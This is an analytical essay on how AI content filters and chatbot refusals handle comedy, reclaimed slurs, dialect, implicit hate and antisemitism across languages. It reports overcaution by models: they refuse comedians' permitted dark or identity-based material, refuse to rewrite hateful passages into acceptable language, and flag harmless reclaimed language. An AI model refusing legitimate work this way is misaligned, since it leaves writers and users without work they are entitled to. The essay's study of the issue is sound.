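In August 2023, Google DeepMind researchers began running workshops with comedians who already used AI in their work. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) describes how 20 comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires and discussed the results. They rated the models' support for creative work at an average of 54.6 out of 100. One comedian compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist".

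One comedian tried to write a monologue about Asian women. The model answered that it was committed to "fostering a respectful and inclusive environment". Another participant then pointed out that a model had agreed to write a monologue from the perspective of a white man.

The two requests were not quite equivalent, because a monologue *about* Asian women could make fun of them, while one *from the perspective of* a white man lets him speak for himself. The comedians also didn't repeat the requests to see how often each failed. Still, their complaint is plausible, because Kim and colleagues found similar differences in their larger experiment when they swapped the groups in requests for jokes.

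Other participants had trouble with subjects they considered central to their acts. One had to find substitutes for "white supremacy" and "terrorist", and another said the model treated their dark jokes as signs of suicidal intent. Several argued that writers already cut offensive material themselves, and that a model shouldn't do it before they have had a chance to explore the idea.

These refusals probably came from behaviour training rather than a separate output filter, though the comedians had no way to tell. The difference matters because a producer can adjust a filter's threshold but can't easily change how a rented model was trained. The study involved 20 people and models from 2023, and it doesn't measure how common such refusals are.

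A model may refuse to make hateful text less hateful. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful passages in acceptable language. The models refused more often when the passages attacked people for their nationality, religion or political beliefs. Refusals occurred far less often when the researchers translated English passages into Chinese, had a model rewrite them, and translated the results back into English.

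### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

The best-known evidence of bias against a dialect is a 2019 study led by Maarten Sap. According to Sabadin and colleagues, it found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Part of the bias came from the labellers, who marked fewer African American English tweets as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

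Sap and others later found that labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. A classifier trained on those labellers' ratings would wrongly flag some of what Black people write and miss some of the abuse aimed at them.

Much newer systems still have difficulty with reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems, four general language models and Perspective API on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and a sexist insult for women. It compared their judgements with those of at least five members of the relevant community, who had decided whether each post reclaimed the word or used it to demean.

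Agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 out of 1. It was worst for the n-word, where nearly every system did worse than chance. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems beat that figure, and only when their prompts included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

The comparison put the filters at a disadvantage. The people judging the posts were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, information a filter usually lacks. Some systems also weren't designed for the task. WildGuard, which flagged every post that reclaimed a slur, was built to check requests to chatbots, and the researchers counted its warning about a harmful request as a judgement that the slur was derogatory.

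Chance and Chang also changed the written policy of ShieldGemma, a Google filter, to allow reclaimed language. The filter's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that the rule helped a little, but it also made the filter more likely to miss real attacks. A producer who adds an exception for reclaimed words should test it on hateful lines as well as harmless ones.

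Comedy is also hard to filter, because some reclaimed language sounds hostile on purpose. Drag performers trade elaborate insults to build solidarity and cope with hostility from outsiders. In a 2021 study that Sabadin and colleagues summarise, a toxicity classifier rated a significant number of prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, who can write politely about removing other people from a country.

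### Hate without a slur

Filters can also miss hate that is politely worded. *Socio-Culturally Aware Evaluation Framework for LLM-Based Content Moderation* (2024) includes a machine-written example in which the speaker is sure that African migrants are "very grateful" for the generous welfare they get from European taxpayers. None of the words are offensive, and someone could sincerely say something similar about a real scheme, but when read as irony, the example portrays African migrants as a burden on everyone else.

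Researchers created ToxiGen, the collection used in several of the experiments above, to train and test detectors on this kind of implicit hate. Sabadin and colleagues cite two more recent tests that suggest the problem persists. SEAHateCheck, a 2026 test of Southeast Asian languages, found continuing weaknesses on implicit hate. In a 2025 study in 28 languages, language models struggled to recognize subtle insults and bias.

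A filter can miss even an attack that contains an offensive word. In Chance and Chang's test, OpenAI's filter gave many derogatory posts a hate score close to zero, especially those containing the sexist insult. People use that word so often in friendly or trivial ways that its presence may give a classifier little evidence of hate. This would be the same effect that helped the HateCheck classifiers with harmless swearing, but here it hides an attack.

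Implicit hate is hard to spot in sitcom writing because jokes often depend on what a line leaves unsaid, like the earlier one about handing the Chinese friend the bill. To catch that joke, a filter would have to recognize the belief behind it. It would also have to let through a scene in which the friend gets the sum badly wrong and everyone else has to admit what they had assumed.

### Antisemitism in English and Persian

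Chatbots can miss prejudice in one language that they recognize in another. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions in both English and Persian. Its report *Lost in Translation*, published in July, reports that all four were less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English.

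When asked in English whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope. When asked in Persian, it mostly discussed national interests and military strategy and rarely mentioned antisemitism. The Persian word is a common insult, so training data probably contains many uses of it without any objection. ADL also thinks that Persian source material contains fewer explanations of why such language is antisemitic.

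The examples are convincing, but the study doesn't measure the size of the gap. ADL's researchers read the answers and described the patterns without publishing a rate for each model. They worked from machine translations of the Persian answers, and a native speaker checked a sample of only 20. ADL also reports 800 answers, but asking four chatbots eight questions ten times in two languages would produce 640.

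Some of the differences had little to do with prejudice. Persian answers were shorter and often read as if the war had not begun, which made them worse on any subject. A better test of prejudice would use questions that don't depend on recent news.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available filters, from a simple word list to two recent systems based on language models, on hateful and harmless sentences in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of filter and language, the filter was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart. The more capable filters did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages had widened as filters improved.

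Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, an online safety company, so they have a commercial interest in showing that existing filters are inadequate. But their warning about measurement is sound. A filter that recognizes almost nothing in a language will produce hardly any false positives in it, so an audit that counts only false positives will make the filter appear to treat that language well.

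### The case for strict filters

People who favour strict filters can point to what happened when social media companies did too little. Sabadin and colleagues cite a human-rights review, commissioned by Facebook, which found that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people from using its site to incite violence in Myanmar. ADL's Daniel Kelley told JNS that technology companies began dealing with antisemitism on social media "after the horse had left the barn", and ADL wants AI companies to act sooner. The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* reports that ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, called for safeguards "with the same rigor in every language".

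They can also argue that a machine has less right than a person to use offensive language. A comedian who uses a reclaimed slur belongs to the group it targets and answers to the audience. Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can do neither, and one of their participants expected an AI's attempt at such material to be offensive and unfit for people to hear.

The strength of this argument depends on whose speech the filter blocks. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses the philosopher Fisher's view that text a user generates with a language model is not automatically the user's speech, though it can become attributable to them. On this view, a comedian who edits and performs a generated monologue has a strong claim to protection, while the makers of an unattended show like *Nothing, Forever*, who see each line when the audience does, have a much weaker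 one.

The comedians' main objection is that strict filters often silence the people they are supposed to protect. This is a good argument against crude filters, but it doesn't show that a lenient filter would serve those people better. A strict filter may block a gay writer's harmless scene, but the same writer may also watch another show and hear an insult that a lenient filter let through.

### Who pays for each mistake

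A false negative does most harm to the people the hateful line attacks. It can also harm the show, as when Mismatch Media lost two weeks on Twitch. Anyone can record the line and send it to a journalist, whereas a false positive leaves nothing to record. It harms writers whose material disappears and viewers who would have liked to see it, most of whom never learn that it existed. Companies therefore hear far more about hate they let through than about harmless text they block. Proebsting and colleagues consider the resulting caution understandable, given the harm that AI systems have done.

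An overall error rate can hide this problem even from a producer who looks for it. Suppose a show generates 1,000 harmless lines a week, 50 of them for its only gay character, and the filter wrongly flags 20 per cent of that character's lines and 1 per cent of everyone else's. Overall, it flags just under 2 per cent, which looks minor, and the software quickly writes replacements. But one in five of the gay character's lines has been replaced, probably by one that mentions being gay less often. The producer would notice this only by counting false positives separately for each character.
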